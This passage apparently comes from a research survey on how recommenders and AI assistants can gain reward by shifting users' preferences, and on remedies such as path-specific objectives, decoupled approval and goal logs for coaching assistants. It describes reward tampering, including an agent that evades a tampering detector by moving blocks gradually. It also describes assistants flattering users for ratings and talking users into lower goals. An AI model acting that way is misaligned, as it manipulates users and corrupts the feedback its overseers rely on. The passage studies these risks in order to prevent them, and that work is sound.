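|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 0.2 in the first week and stays there | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Grows by 0.05 a week to reach 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
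| Jumps to 0.5 for one week, then disappears | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The paper presents the cap as a limit on speed, but the cap as written limits the size of the gap at each step. With a budget of 2 and a cap of 0.3, the sudden lasting jump passes and the slow change fails. A designer who cares about speed should limit the last column as well. Speed matters because a slow change gives the user time to notice and object, although a very slow one may go unnoticed.

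Because the gaps are added up, a lasting change uses more of the budget every week. A gap of 0.1 that persists for a year uses 5.2, about ten times as much as the one-week jump in the table. That suits someone worried about lasting influence, but brief shifts can matter too. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a preregistered study of 200 American adults who reasoned about a decision. Those who discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini gave more priority to personal concerns than a comparison group with non-interactive AI. The shift had receded by the next task, so it would use little of a cumulative budget, but someone might have made the decision while it lasted.

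The formula compares average preferences, so it can miss influence that works in both directions. If a system is equally likely to push a user 0.3 toward celebrity news or 0.3 away from it, the measured gap is zero. Measuring the gap for each possible course and then averaging the results would fix this. *Constructive Alignment* includes no experiment and leaves designers to choose the budget, the cap, the baseline and the measure of distance.

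A fixed limit on predicted shift lets a system pursue whichever shift within the limit brings the most engagement, whereas a penalty discourages even small shifts. Using both would make sense, because the limit would still hold when a large gain outweighed the penalty. Neither does much good if the forecast misses most of the shift.

Users can also limit shifts in their opinions themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who click less each time they find that their opinion has moved too far from where it began. A user who starts by clicking 80 percent of the time and halves that rate each time would be down to 10 percent after three reductions. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that the rate falls to zero if the recommendations and the opinions of the user's contacts stay far enough from the starting opinion. This protects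 the user's opinion, but the user stops using the recommender. The model also assumes that users know exactly how far their opinions have moved, which in practice would require the platform to tell them.

### Attempts to use these methods

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested either the penalty or the limits on a live recommender or a chat assistant. The obstacles that *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) identified are still relevant. It left to future work efficient methods for using real data to estimate how preferences change, and noted that online experiments need access to a real platform or careful small studies that stand in for one.

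The nearest attempts start with real data and simulate how users change. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) is by a team that includes Meta researchers. It presents policies that balance clicks against the consumption of harmful content and account for how recommendations change users' interests. In tests on film data with simulated changes in interests, the policies did better than the alternatives at achieving both goals together. The approach requires someone to label content as harmful, so it would not detect a system that moves users from one harmless taste to another.

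*Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024) adds a polarization penalty to the engagement objective of a recommender that has only click data and no information about how opinions change. In its simplest form, the penalty grows with the square of each opinion's strength, so it treats a strong view that someone held before joining the platform the same as one the platform created. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) instead has a recommender occasionally show content that differs from the user's opinion. It simulates 100 users over 30 steps to examine how the amount of such content affects the trade-off between engagement and polarization.

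Variety alone is not enough of a safeguard. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* describes a simulated recommender that scored higher on both engagement and diversity than a standard rule but had potentially undesirable properties. The standard rule provably makes the best trade-off between engagement and diversity when users' preferences never change.

The method is harder to test on chat assistants because their users reply in their own words, while the logit rule describes choices from a list. Carroll and colleagues mention that a developer could forecast behavior directly, without the choice model, but the forecast would then no longer distinguish a change in what people want from a change in what they do. An assistant that offers options, such as the one that suggests films and local events, would be easier to start with. Its developer could log each list of suggestions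 and the user's choice, randomize a small share of the suggestions to provide the natural reference, and fit a choice model to the data. The developer could then compare the forecast with the results of a randomized trial before using it in training.

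## Removing the reward for influence that runs through preferences

Carroll and colleagues count the extra engagement from a preference shift as reward, then subtract a penalty for the shift. In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues proposed leaving that engagement out of the reward. Their training target rewards a recommender for showing posts that suit the reader, but not for making the reader easier to please later. A developer cannot simply delete the unwanted clicks, because clicks look the same in the logs however the system produced them. The method separates them by tracing how each action leads to reward.

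### A diagram of causes

A causal influence diagram shows a decision, the things it affects and the reward. An arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw one for a recommender that chooses posts and earns clicks. Two routes lead from its choice to its reward:

- posts → clicks
- posts → the reader's later opinions → clicks

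The designers want the system to earn reward by showing posts that the reader already likes, but it can also earn reward by changing what the reader likes.

Kasirzadeh and Evans explain why the reader's interests belong in the diagram even when the system has no record of them. Suppose two students have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One follows politics, and the other clicked after recognizing friends in the photos. Their records are identical, but the first is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore has an arrow from interests to clicks. It also has one from recommendations to later interests, because reading can change interests.

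### The test for an incentive

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive with a thought experiment. Take a recommender with the best possible policy and keep its posts as they are, but give the reader the opinions that some other choice of posts would have produced. If this changes the expected reward, and would do so for every best policy, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the reader's opinions. In symbols, the condition is

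E[U(X under d)] ≠ E[U]

where U is the total reward, X is the reader's opinions and d is the other choice. Suppose the best policy shows an inflammatory post, after which the reader clicks on 70 percent of what follows. If the same later posts would get only 40 percent from a reader who had seen something calm, the incentive exists.

The researchers prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when its arrows lead from the decision through X to the reward. The reader's later opinions lie on such a path, but the opinions the reader held before seeing any posts do not, because no post can change them.

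The incentive can't exist without a path through the user's preferences, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible, since the diagram contains no numbers. If every taste brought in the same number of clicks, the path would still be there, but changing tastes wouldn't increase clicks. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't compare the strength of incentives. The test also requires the designer to know the causal relationships, and the diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time.

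### Delicate state

A designer could keep the incentive to influence users and reward the system for giving them good preferences, but someone would have to decide which preferences are good. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and acting on it deliberately can easily cause harm. Their main example is political beliefs, which it may be unethical to rank. Other rewards might be illegal to use, as when a trading system would earn more by moving a market price, or impossible to enforce, as when the system can alter the mechanism that delivers the reward.

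The rest of the environment is robust state, which a designer can reward in the ordinary way. A recommender's use of bandwidth, for example, has a known cost. The method leaves the designer to decide what counts as delicate, which is partly an ethical judgment.

### Calculating the reward that remains

A path-specific objective counts only the reward that an action earns through permitted causal routes. To remove the route through preferences, the developer takes four steps for each action under consideration:

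1. Choose a default action, such as showing an unpersonalized feed, and assume some policy for the steps after it.
2. Forecast how the user's preferences would develop after the default action.
3. Simulate the action under consideration, letting it affect everything except the preferences, which take the values forecast in step 2.
4. Train the system on the reward from that simulation.

Ordinary training scores an action *a* by U(a, Z(a)), where Z(a) is the preferences that the action produces. The path-specific objective instead uses U(a, Z(default)). It also subtracts the default action's reward, but this is the same for every action and so doesn't change which one is best.

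On the site from the section on testing, the user clicked on 40 percent of familiar items and 20 percent of a new kind, but would click on 70 percent of the new kind after seeing it for five steps. Over nine steps, showing the new kind to build up that taste earned 3.8 expected clicks, compared with 3.6 for showing familiar items. If the simulation holds the user's taste fixed, the user keeps clicking on 20 percent of the new kind, and showing it earns only 1.8 expected clicks. It then scores half as much as showing familiar items, however long the horizon.

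The developer repeats the calculation at each decision, starting from the user's actual situation. If the user independently develops a taste for the new kind of item, the next forecast can start from that taste, and the site can cater to it without having gained from creating it.

### Three ways to fill in the preferences

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to choose the values for step 2.

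| Version | Preferences used in the simulation | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Those the user would develop under a trusted default policy | A simulator of the user and the system |
| State baseline | Those predicted by a rule for how preferences usually change | Knowledge of how they usually change |
| Fixed value | The user's preferences at a chosen moment | A record of those preferences |

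They consider the policy baseline the most principled and treat the other two as shortcuts for when nobody can build a good enough simulator. A policy baseline needs a default, which again raises the problem of defining inaction. A fixed value avoids that problem but leaves out natural changes in preferences. The developer also has to choose which moment's preferences to use. Using the preferences the user had at the time of each decision lets the system follow the user's own changes, while continuing to use those from the day the user signed up results in reward lock-in.

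In all three versions, the preferences used in the simulation must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being judged. An assistant's memory profile could easily break this rule, because it may record interests that the assistant's own suggestions produced. For example, if a user asks about a film the assistant suggested, and the developer scores the suggestion using the profile as updated after that question, the suggestion gets credit for changing the profile. The developer should instead use a copy of the profile saved before the suggestion.

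### The ice-cream example

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the objective on a small invented problem. An agent gets points for reaching an ice cream, and more if it arrives before the ice cream melts. The long path always works but earns only 1 point, because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short path would earn 10 points, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but opens the short path.

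The person's position is the delicate state. An ordinary agent barges the person out of the way and takes the short path, for 10 points. If the designers had known to penalize barging by 11 points, its total would have been −1. The path-specific agent is trained as though the person always remains on the path. The short path is always blocked in that simulation, so barging is useless and the agent takes the long path for 1 point. It would still score 1 with the penalty, so it is the better agent by the designers' real standard.

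Farquhar and colleagues then made the agent choose at random 10 percent of the time. Occasionally it pushed the person into the river by accident, and it then took the short path, since the person was already in the water. It averaged 1.43 points without the penalty for pushing the person in and 0.9 with it, which implies that it did so in about one run in 20. An agent that refused the short path even after an accident would have done worse.

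A penalty for barging would also have worked in this simple example, but the path-specific agent didn't need one. That matters when nobody can say how large the penalty for changing someone's beliefs should be. But the agent still takes advantage of a change once it has happened. A recommender trained this way would have nothing to gain by making Bob a conspiracy theorist, but if he became one for some other reason, it would serve him conspiracy content.

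### The simulated news site again

The other test reused the news site of Krueger and colleagues, where selection among recommenders had increased the drift in readers' interests. Farquhar and colleagues treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust, because they thought a site may fairly win loyalty with good service. They changed only the score used in selection, so that it measured how accurate each recommender would have been if readers' interests had taken the default values.

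They tried all three versions. The fixed value was each reader's starting interests, and the policy baseline was a recommender that chose at random. The state baseline assumed that readers became slightly keener on their favorite topic at each step. Over 100 runs with different random starts, all three slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, though the policy baseline slowed it slightly more. Accuracy stayed about the same, and loyalty changed as fast as before, as intended. The calculation added less than 15 percent to training time. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had tried, at first reduced drift by slowing learning, but eventually led to more drift.

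Readers' interests still drifted under the path-specific objective. They drifted even when a policy chose articles at random, because the simulation makes readers more interested in whatever they see. Drift is faster when a reader sees the same topic repeatedly, as happens when a recommender predicts well, so part of the drift in this simulation is a by-product of giving people what they like. Farquhar and colleagues did not score whether the outcome was good for readers, because they had no standard for how readers' preferences ought to change.

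The experiment changed only the selection score, so a company may be able to use the idea to choose between model versions without rebuilding its training. The company would still need to estimate what users would have wanted under the default.

### Harm that needs no incentive

Removing an incentive does not prevent the accidental change described in the first section, such as the drift under random recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if unintended effects on it are unlikely to be bad, and their method protects people only when the state is stable. They suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable, because they already withstand pressure from many directions. Preferences would be unstable if, for instance, the content a user finds most interesting also tends to radicalize them. A recommender would then radicalize people by showing them what they like,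 even though it gained nothing from the change.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally distinguishes intended effects from side effects. In its example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good once that outcome was guaranteed. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to collect it. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it. This kind of intention has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive. But Alice has still lost her car, and a user whose tastes narrowed as a side effect is no better off than if the system had intended it.

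In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues define incentives to influence more broadly than instrumental control incentives. One example is an objective that rewards a system only for being unpredictable. The best policy acts at random and may change people, even though its reward doesn't depend on how they change. This objective creates no instrumental control incentive, but the broader definition is meant to include such cases. An auditor checking whether users are safe needs the broader definition, while a developer deciding what to remove from the reward needs the narrower one.

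Some harm also comes through the route that a path-specific objective still permits. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that can show a user comedy, drama or something addictive. The user watches anything addictive and anything that matches their taste, so showing only addictive content earns the same reward as matching their taste. Neither policy has to change the user's preferences, so an objective that blocks the route through preferences would still reward both equally.

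Blocking that route can also stop a long horizon from deterring clickbait. If the developer treats trust as delicate and holds it at its present level, the simulated user never becomes disillusioned, so clickbait looks attractive at every step, as it did under the natural-shift reward. In the news experiment, loyalty stayed in the robust state, so a recommender that lost readers could still lose reward. A developer should keep trust in the robust state too, provided that rewarding trust doesn't give the system a worse way to win it.

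### A user that no experiment can produce

The path-specific score is calculated for a hypothetical reader who does not exist. Suppose a site wants to measure the value of a sports story apart from its effect on a reader's tastes. It needs a reader who saw the story but has the tastes she would have had without it. The story may also make her more loyal, so that she returns more often and clicks more. Those clicks count because loyalty is robust. But returning more often also exposes her to more stories, which change her tastes, and the calculation must leave that effect out. It therefore has to use her raised level of loyalty for the effect on her clicks and her old level for the effect on her tastes, although a real reader has only one level of loyalty.

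A randomized trial that compares people who saw the story with people who did not measures only the story's total effect. Farquhar and colleagues cite a proof that no experiment can isolate the part of that effect their objective requires, except for effects within a single step. The developer therefore has to add assumptions. A simulation can satisfy them by design, because a program can run the same simulated reader twice with the same random events. Whether the result holds for real people depends on how well the simulated reader resembles them.

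The developer also has to decide how to divide a person into variables, and to measure at least some of the delicate ones. Farquhar and colleagues suggest starting with forecasting work like that of Carroll and colleagues. As the last section showed, such a model can greatly underestimate a shift in preferences. With this method, a poor forecast can make the system serve the wrong preferences, but Farquhar and colleagues argue that it does not bring back the incentive to influence preferences, because the system's action still can't change the values in the simulation.

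### Frozen preference models

Everitt and colleagues proposed a simpler version in 2021. The developer trains a model of the user's preferences separately, freezes it, and rewards the recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of the user's actual clicks. In the diagram, the reward no longer depends on the user's later opinions, so the path through them disappears. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a path-specific objective with a fixed value.

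Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that freezing the model solves the problem, because it leads to reward lock-in when users develop new interests for their own reasons. The developer has to update the model to reflect those interests without also including the recommender's influence, and nobody knows how to separate the two reliably. Kasirzadeh and Evans also explain why several other remedies, designed to stop a system from tampering with its own reward, do not apply to recommenders. Those remedies assume that the hidden quantity they protect has no effect on what happens next, but a user's interests affect every later click. The general version by Farquhar and colleagues does allow for that effect.

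A frozen user model may also fail to remove the incentive. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) treats influence as goal-directed if a system would adapt its policy when its influence worked differently. Suppose the developer trains the user model on past clicks, and readers in those records who saw an outraged story clicked more on the next one. The model learns that outrage raises later clicks, so a recommender rewarded by the model's predictions can learn to show outrage early, even though no real reader affects its reward during training. If people had reacted differently to outrage, the records, the model and the recommender's policy would all have been different.

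Everitt and colleagues set a condition meant to keep the incentive from surviving inside the user model. The model must predict whether the original user would click, for example by estimating the clicks each post would get if it were offered on its own. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the diagram alone can't settle whether the incentive is gone, because the same diagram fits a model that meets the condition and one that doesn't. They include the path-specific paper among the works this doubt affects, though they credit it with describing the intended procedure in more detail. A developer can check by changing how simulated users respond to content, then regenerating the logs and retraining both the user model and the recommender. If the recommender's policy adapts to exploit the new response, the incentive has survived inside the user model.

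### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) begin *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* with the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is. The assistant may learn to make the user more generous with ratings, or to simplify the user's preferences. They propose having the user rate an action other than the one the system takes. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and has the user rate the other. Training then adjusts the policy according to the rating.

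Suppose a useful reply deserves a rating of 6 and a flattering one a 3, but receiving flattery puts the user in a mood that adds 5 to any rating. Under ordinary training, flattery gets an 8 and beats the useful reply. With decoupling, the assistant sends one reply and the user rates a separate one, so the mood comes from the reply sent rather than the one rated. If the assistant sends flattery half the time, the mood adds 2.5 on average to the ratings of both kinds of reply. The useful reply then averages 8.5 and the flattering one 5.5, which preserves the 3-point difference between the ratings they deserve.

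The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks recorded the agent's feedback, and the agent could corrupt the record by moving the blocks. Each result is an average over two training runs.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of its own actions (two versions) | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
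| Decoupled approval (two versions) | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |
| True reward, with no blocks in between | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6 percent is roughly the rate of accidents. Much of the improvement came from training the agent one step at a time on approval that already took later consequences into account, without decoupling. The approval signal came from a network trained on the true reward, so the experiment does not show whether people could supply it. The researchers also tried penalizing tampering that a trained detector caught. The agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed, and it ended up tampering in 84 percent of episodes.

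The proof that decoupling works assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount. A generous mood might do that, but a preference shift usually does not. Suppose a user would rate a concert suggestion 6 and a film suggestion 5, but receiving a film suggestion increases their taste for films and adds 5 to their rating of film suggestions only. If the assistant suggests films half the time, film ratings average 7.5, and training favors films over concerts. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and suspect that the method could still work if the system seldom chose them. The example is consistent with this, since film ratings average only 5.5 if the assistant suggests films 10 percent of the time, and training then favors concerts. Above 20 percent, training favors films, and each further film suggestion strengthens the effect.

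Farquhar and colleagues interpret decoupled approval as a policy baseline whose default policy is the system's own, sampled separately. They argue that this method and frozen models both assume that the protected state is stable, an assumption the original papers had not acknowledged. An assistant trained with decoupled approval would still change its user if ordinary, well-meant suggestions were enough to do so.

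### Applying the idea to assistants

*MONA* (2025) applies the same graphical test to a method for stopping systems from cheating on their reward over several steps. The method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval and ignores everything that comes later. *MONA* proves that the system has an instrumental control incentive on the situation right after its action, and on the resulting reward and approval, but not on any later situation. An ordinary long-horizon system has this incentive on every later situation too.

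For a personalized assistant, this would remove the gain from changing a user's tastes over months, but not the gain from affecting the user within the step that earns the approval. If the user is also the overseer, a reply that flatters or frightens them can still win approval immediately, so the overseer should be someone the reply isn't meant to influence. An overseer who judges long-term effects also has to decide which changes in the user are good, which is the question path-specific training tries to avoid.

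A developer could try a path-specific objective on the simulated users of Williams and colleagues, who acted on an assistant's risky advice, enjoyed the result and rated the next reply in a good mood. The developer would simulate each user twice, once with the assistant's advice and once with a cautious default reply. The rating of the next reply would use the mood from the cautious version, so the assistant would no longer be rewarded for the good mood that followed when it encouraged someone to gamble. This would not help in Williams and colleagues' therapy environment, where users already wanted encouragement and rated it highly at once, so preventing that kind of feedback gaming would require better ratings.

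*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* holds that personalization must stay subordinate to autonomy and non-manipulation, and that predicting what a user will accept is not enough to make it better. Path-specific training is one way to put part of that principle into the reward, but only during training. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues distinguish restricting what a system can do to people from hiding an incentive by optimizing as though the system's outputs had no effect on them. Path-specific training only hides the incentive. Real users can still become easier to satisfy, and if the company later fine-tunes the assistant on their ratings, or keeps whichever version retains the most users, the system is again rewarded for changing their preferences.

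## Coaching assistants that are asked to change habits

The remedies described so far try to stop a system from gaining by changing its users. But people who sign up with a coaching assistant want it to change them, for example by getting them to walk more or stop smoking, so a rule against influence would forbid the service they asked for. The developer has to distinguish the change a user requested from other changes that would leave the user just as content.

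Alice, from the first section, told her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but she later tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant's replies may have led her to this request, since soothing her worries about her health scored better than helping her eat well.

Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chat assistants on human judgments resembles scoring everything by the user's final preferences. Under that objective, the assistant is not penalized for going against what Alice wanted when she made her first request. Scoring by her initial preferences would respect that request but risk reward lock-in.

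### The satisfaction shortcut

People are dissatisfied with a habit when their behavior falls short of a standard they hold. We can write this as

D = S − B

where S is the standard, B is the behavior and D is the dissatisfaction. A coach can reduce D by raising B, which is what the user asked for. It can also take a satisfaction shortcut, which means making the user content by lowering S.

Suppose a user walks 4,000 steps a day and wants to walk 8,000. Good coaching adds 200 steps a day each week and closes the gap in twenty weeks. Persuading the user that 5,000 is enough removes three-quarters of the gap at once. A system trained on satisfaction would try to minimize total dissatisfaction, which is the sum of the gaps at the start of each week.

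| What the assistant does | Total gap over 20 weeks | Total gap over a year | Daily steps after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches the user to 8,000 | 42,000 | 42,000 | 8,000 |
| Persuades the user that 5,000 is enough, then does nothing | 20,000 | 52,000 | 4,000 |
| Persuades the user that 5,000 is enough, then coaches to 5,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

A longer horizon does not solve the problem. Honest coaching overtakes persuasion alone after 42 weeks, but lowering the standard and then coaching the user to meet it beats honest coaching at every horizon. Under this combined strategy, the user also makes real progress and is happy with the result.

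One possible remedy is the path-specific training described in the last section. The developer can treat the standard as delicate and hold it at 8,000 when calculating the reward, while still rewarding the assistant for changing the behavior. Lowering the standard then earns no reward. But a fixed standard would be wrong for users who have good reason to change it.

### When a lower goal is the right one

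In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster gives the classic account of people who stop wanting what they can't have. His example is the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation and contrasts it with deliberately shaping one's own desires, as someone might do after accepting that a career is out of reach. The fox doesn't notice his change of mind, which makes him content even though he still has no grapes. A coaching assistant can speed up this process by giving users reasons to think that what they can't have isn't worth wanting.

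Some users should relax their goals, however. Someone with an injured knee may need to walk less for two months. Another user may be aiming for a dangerously low weight, and a third may have a goal of 8,000 steps only because an employer's wellness program set it. In all three cases, a coach that defended the original goal would serve the user badly.

A useful question for the user is, "If walking 8,000 steps took no effort, would you still want to?" The employee may say no, which suggests that the goal was never theirs. Someone who says yes still wants the result and is giving up because it is hard, unless, like the injured user, they have a reason for stopping that someone else can check. The record of how the goal changed is further evidence.

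| Question | Suggests a sound revision | Suggests a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised it first? | The user, or the user's doctor | The assistant |
| What changed? | A fact such as an injury, a diagnosis or a new job | Only how the user feels about falling short |
| When did it happen? | When the new fact came to light | After a run of missed targets |
| What happens to the old goal? | The user returns to it or replaces it for a stated reason | The user now says it never mattered |

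A single proposal to lower a target isn't enough to show that a coaching assistant is taking a shortcut, since a considerate coach will sometimes be the first to notice that a target is too hard. The pattern across many users is more informative. If nearly all the revisions an assistant proposes make targets easier, and satisfaction then jumps while behavior stays the same, the developer should suspect that the assistant is raising satisfaction by lowering users' goals instead of helping users meet them.

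### How mobile-health designers set the reward

Researchers were training systems to change habits before chat assistants became common. HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short walks, is one of the best-documented examples. In its first trial, 37 sedentary adults used the app for 42 days, and up to five times a day it decided at random whether to send a suggestion. The walking suggestions increased steps over the next half hour, but *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that the researchers could no longer detect the effect by day 29.

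A system rewarded only for steps in the next half hour would therefore send too many suggestions, because each one helps a little now and makes later ones less effective. For the next version, *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) added a "dosage" score for the burden of recent messages. At each decision, the score falls by 5 percent, then rises by 1 if the app has sent anything since the last decision. It can approach 20 for a user who gets constant messages, and it halves in just under three days without any. The system compares its estimate of how much a suggestion would help now with its estimate of the later harm at the current dosage.

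Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, charges for burden directly. In Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, the reward is

R = Q − C

where Q is the quality of brushing and C is the cost of a prompt. A sensor in the toothbrush measures Q as the seconds spent brushing, minus the seconds spent pressing too hard. The designers capped Q at 180 seconds so that the system would not encourage people to brush too much. C is zero unless the app sends a prompt. A prompt incurs one charge if the user has been brushing well and has received prompts more than about half the time over the past week. It incurs another if the user has received them more than about 80 percent of the time, however well they brush.

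The learning method considers only the present step, so the penalty accounts for delayed harm that the method would otherwise miss. The designers judge the system by Q alone, so a version does not look successful just for avoiding the penalty. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes their later trial of the app, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics for 70 days each.

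These rewards come from sensors, so neither app could have gained by persuading people that they already walked or brushed enough. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (2024) describes a planned 36-week version of HeartSteps that instead uses a daily survey of users' commitment to being active as the reward. The designers expect a notification to raise commitment only by prompting some activity. That assumption is reasonable for a short notification but not for a chatbot, which can discuss commitment with the user directly. A user who believes that 5,000 steps is plenty might sincerely report full commitment, so the same survey could reward a chatbot for persuading users that they already walk enough.

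The largest test of this approach so far, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to no messages, random messages, messages chosen by fixed rules, or messages chosen by a learning system. The system's reward was the change from a user's usual step count in the 24 hours after a message. Users could rate each message with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the system treated the ratings only as information about the user and made little use of them.

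After one month, the learning group's daily steps had risen by 296 more than those of the group without messages, and by over 200 more than those of the groups sent random or fixed messages. In the second month, its lead over the group without messages was 210 steps, while its leads over the random and fixed groups had shrunk to 147 and 135, which could be due to chance. The analysis covered only the 7,711 people who met the activity criteria and had enough step data, so it may not reflect people who lost interest.

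The researchers were right not to rely on satisfaction. In the exit survey, 49 percent of respondents who had received no messages said they would recommend the messages to friends or family, and 11 percent gave a favorable rating to how well the messages suited them.

### Trials of language-model coaches

A language-model coach can remind people to act and also change what they count as success. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested an exercise app whose chatbot helped people plan their week and adjust the plan as they went. For four weeks, 26 people used this app and 28 used a version without the language model. Both groups became more active, by an average of 1,680 steps a day. The chatbot group gained about 690 fewer steps than the other group, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. The share of people getting the recommended 150 minutes of exercise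 a week rose from 31 to 74 percent with the chatbot and from 41 to 71 percent without it.

Participants' satisfaction with their own activity rose by 1.4 points on a five-point scale in the chatbot group and by 1.0 in the other group. Their belief that their current activity was good for them rose by 1.2 and 0.8 points, respectively. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance, but they suggest that such changes in outlook may come before lasting changes in behavior, as theories of behavior change also hold. But a coach that made people content with less activity would also raise satisfaction without raising steps, and a four-week study is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

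The interviews included signs of both. One participant learned that digging in the garden counted as exercise, which it does. She then judged herself closer to her standard without moving any more, but her judgment had become more accurate. Another said the chatbot "was talking me out of doing the work" by offering to make the plan easier. The app's measure of success would not have shown this, because it divided the exercise people completed by the exercise they had planned, so cutting a plan could raise the score. People with the chatbot completed 87 percent of their plans, compared with 83 percent in the other group.

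Step counts are also an imperfect measure because the plans made with the chatbot included more strength and flexibility training, which a step counter mostly misses. A developer should choose a measure that matches the user's reason for the goal, such as blood pressure for someone whose doctor recommended exercise to lower it.

Ratings can also favor the less effective coach. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of a WhatsApp exercise coach on 13 people over six weeks. All three ran on GPT-4o but expressed different amounts of empathy. Participants often rated the version without empathy as more engaging and useful, but their step counts rose more with the more empathetic versions. The small sample makes this weak evidence, but a company that chose by ratings might have dropped the more effective coach. Participants also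 had trouble telling the versions apart, even though their intention to follow advice grew faster with empathetic coaching. Users may therefore be unable to report how a coach is influencing them.

Other studies measure only which messages people like. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching*, 68 percent of 632 participants preferred a language model's messages to those of human experts when both suited their readiness to change. The study did not measure whether the messages made anyone more active.

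A trial by Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025) shows that researchers can measure coaching over a year without relying on users' opinions of it. The trial compared an automated AI program with human coaches among 368 adults at risk of diabetes, judging success by combinations of weight loss, exercise and blood sugar. The review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reports that 31.7 percent of the AI group and 31.9 percent of the human-coached group succeeded. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* reports that 63.9 percent of the AI group completed the program, compared with 50.3 percent of the human-coached group, so the AI would have looked clearly better if the researchers had judged the programs by completion.

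### Recording, revising and scoring a goal

A developer can allow a goal to change without rewarding the assistant for lowering it. At the start, the assistant should record the date, along with the goal and the reasons for it in the user's own words. For the walker, the entry might read, "8,000 steps a day by the summer, because my doctor is worried about my blood pressure."

The user should then say what would justify revising the goal, before a missed target can influence the answer. Pain, illness or a doctor's advice might justify an immediate revision, while a bad week might not. The agreement should also cover raising the goal, since a coach that raises it too readily can push people too far.

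The developer should score the assistant on outcomes that it cannot change by talking, such as the step count on a watch. One suitable weekly score is the smaller of the user's daily steps and the current goal. In the example, the score starts at 4,000 and rises by 200 each week as the user improves. Lowering the goal to 5,000 would not raise the score now and would limit it later. As with the cap on brushing, the assistant gains nothing by pushing the user past the goal.

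This score creates two smaller problems. The assistant could gain by talking the user into a higher goal, so any revision it proposes, up or down, should take effect only after a delay. The assistant would also lose by accepting a lower goal after an injury, which the developer can deal with by leaving the weeks of injury out of training.

When the assistant proposes a revision, a two-week delay before it takes effect would give the user time to reconsider. The assistant should not raise the subject again during that time. Revisions the user proposes can take effect sooner, and safety revisions should take effect immediately. The log should show who proposed each change and any hints from the assistant that led up to a user's proposal.

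Several months later, someone other than the assistant should show the user the original entry and each revision, and ask whether they still endorse them. The questions should be specific because, as the Fitbit survey showed, people will give favorable answers about a service they never received. These follow-ups should also be short and infrequent. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) treats asking users for information as an action that can reduce later activity, and in some of its simulations a system did best by never asking.

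A user's endorsement isn't enough to justify a changed goal, since Alice would probably endorse what happened to her. A developer can learn more by preventing the assistant from proposing lower goals to a random half of users. If the users who still get these proposals are more satisfied but less active, and few of their goal revisions mention a new fact, the assistant is probably raising satisfaction by lowering goals instead of helping users meet them.

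### Commitments made in advance

Alice's case is harder than the walker's because she asked her assistant to refuse her later requests. Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is named after the best-known commitment of this kind. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas to be released, so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering toward it.

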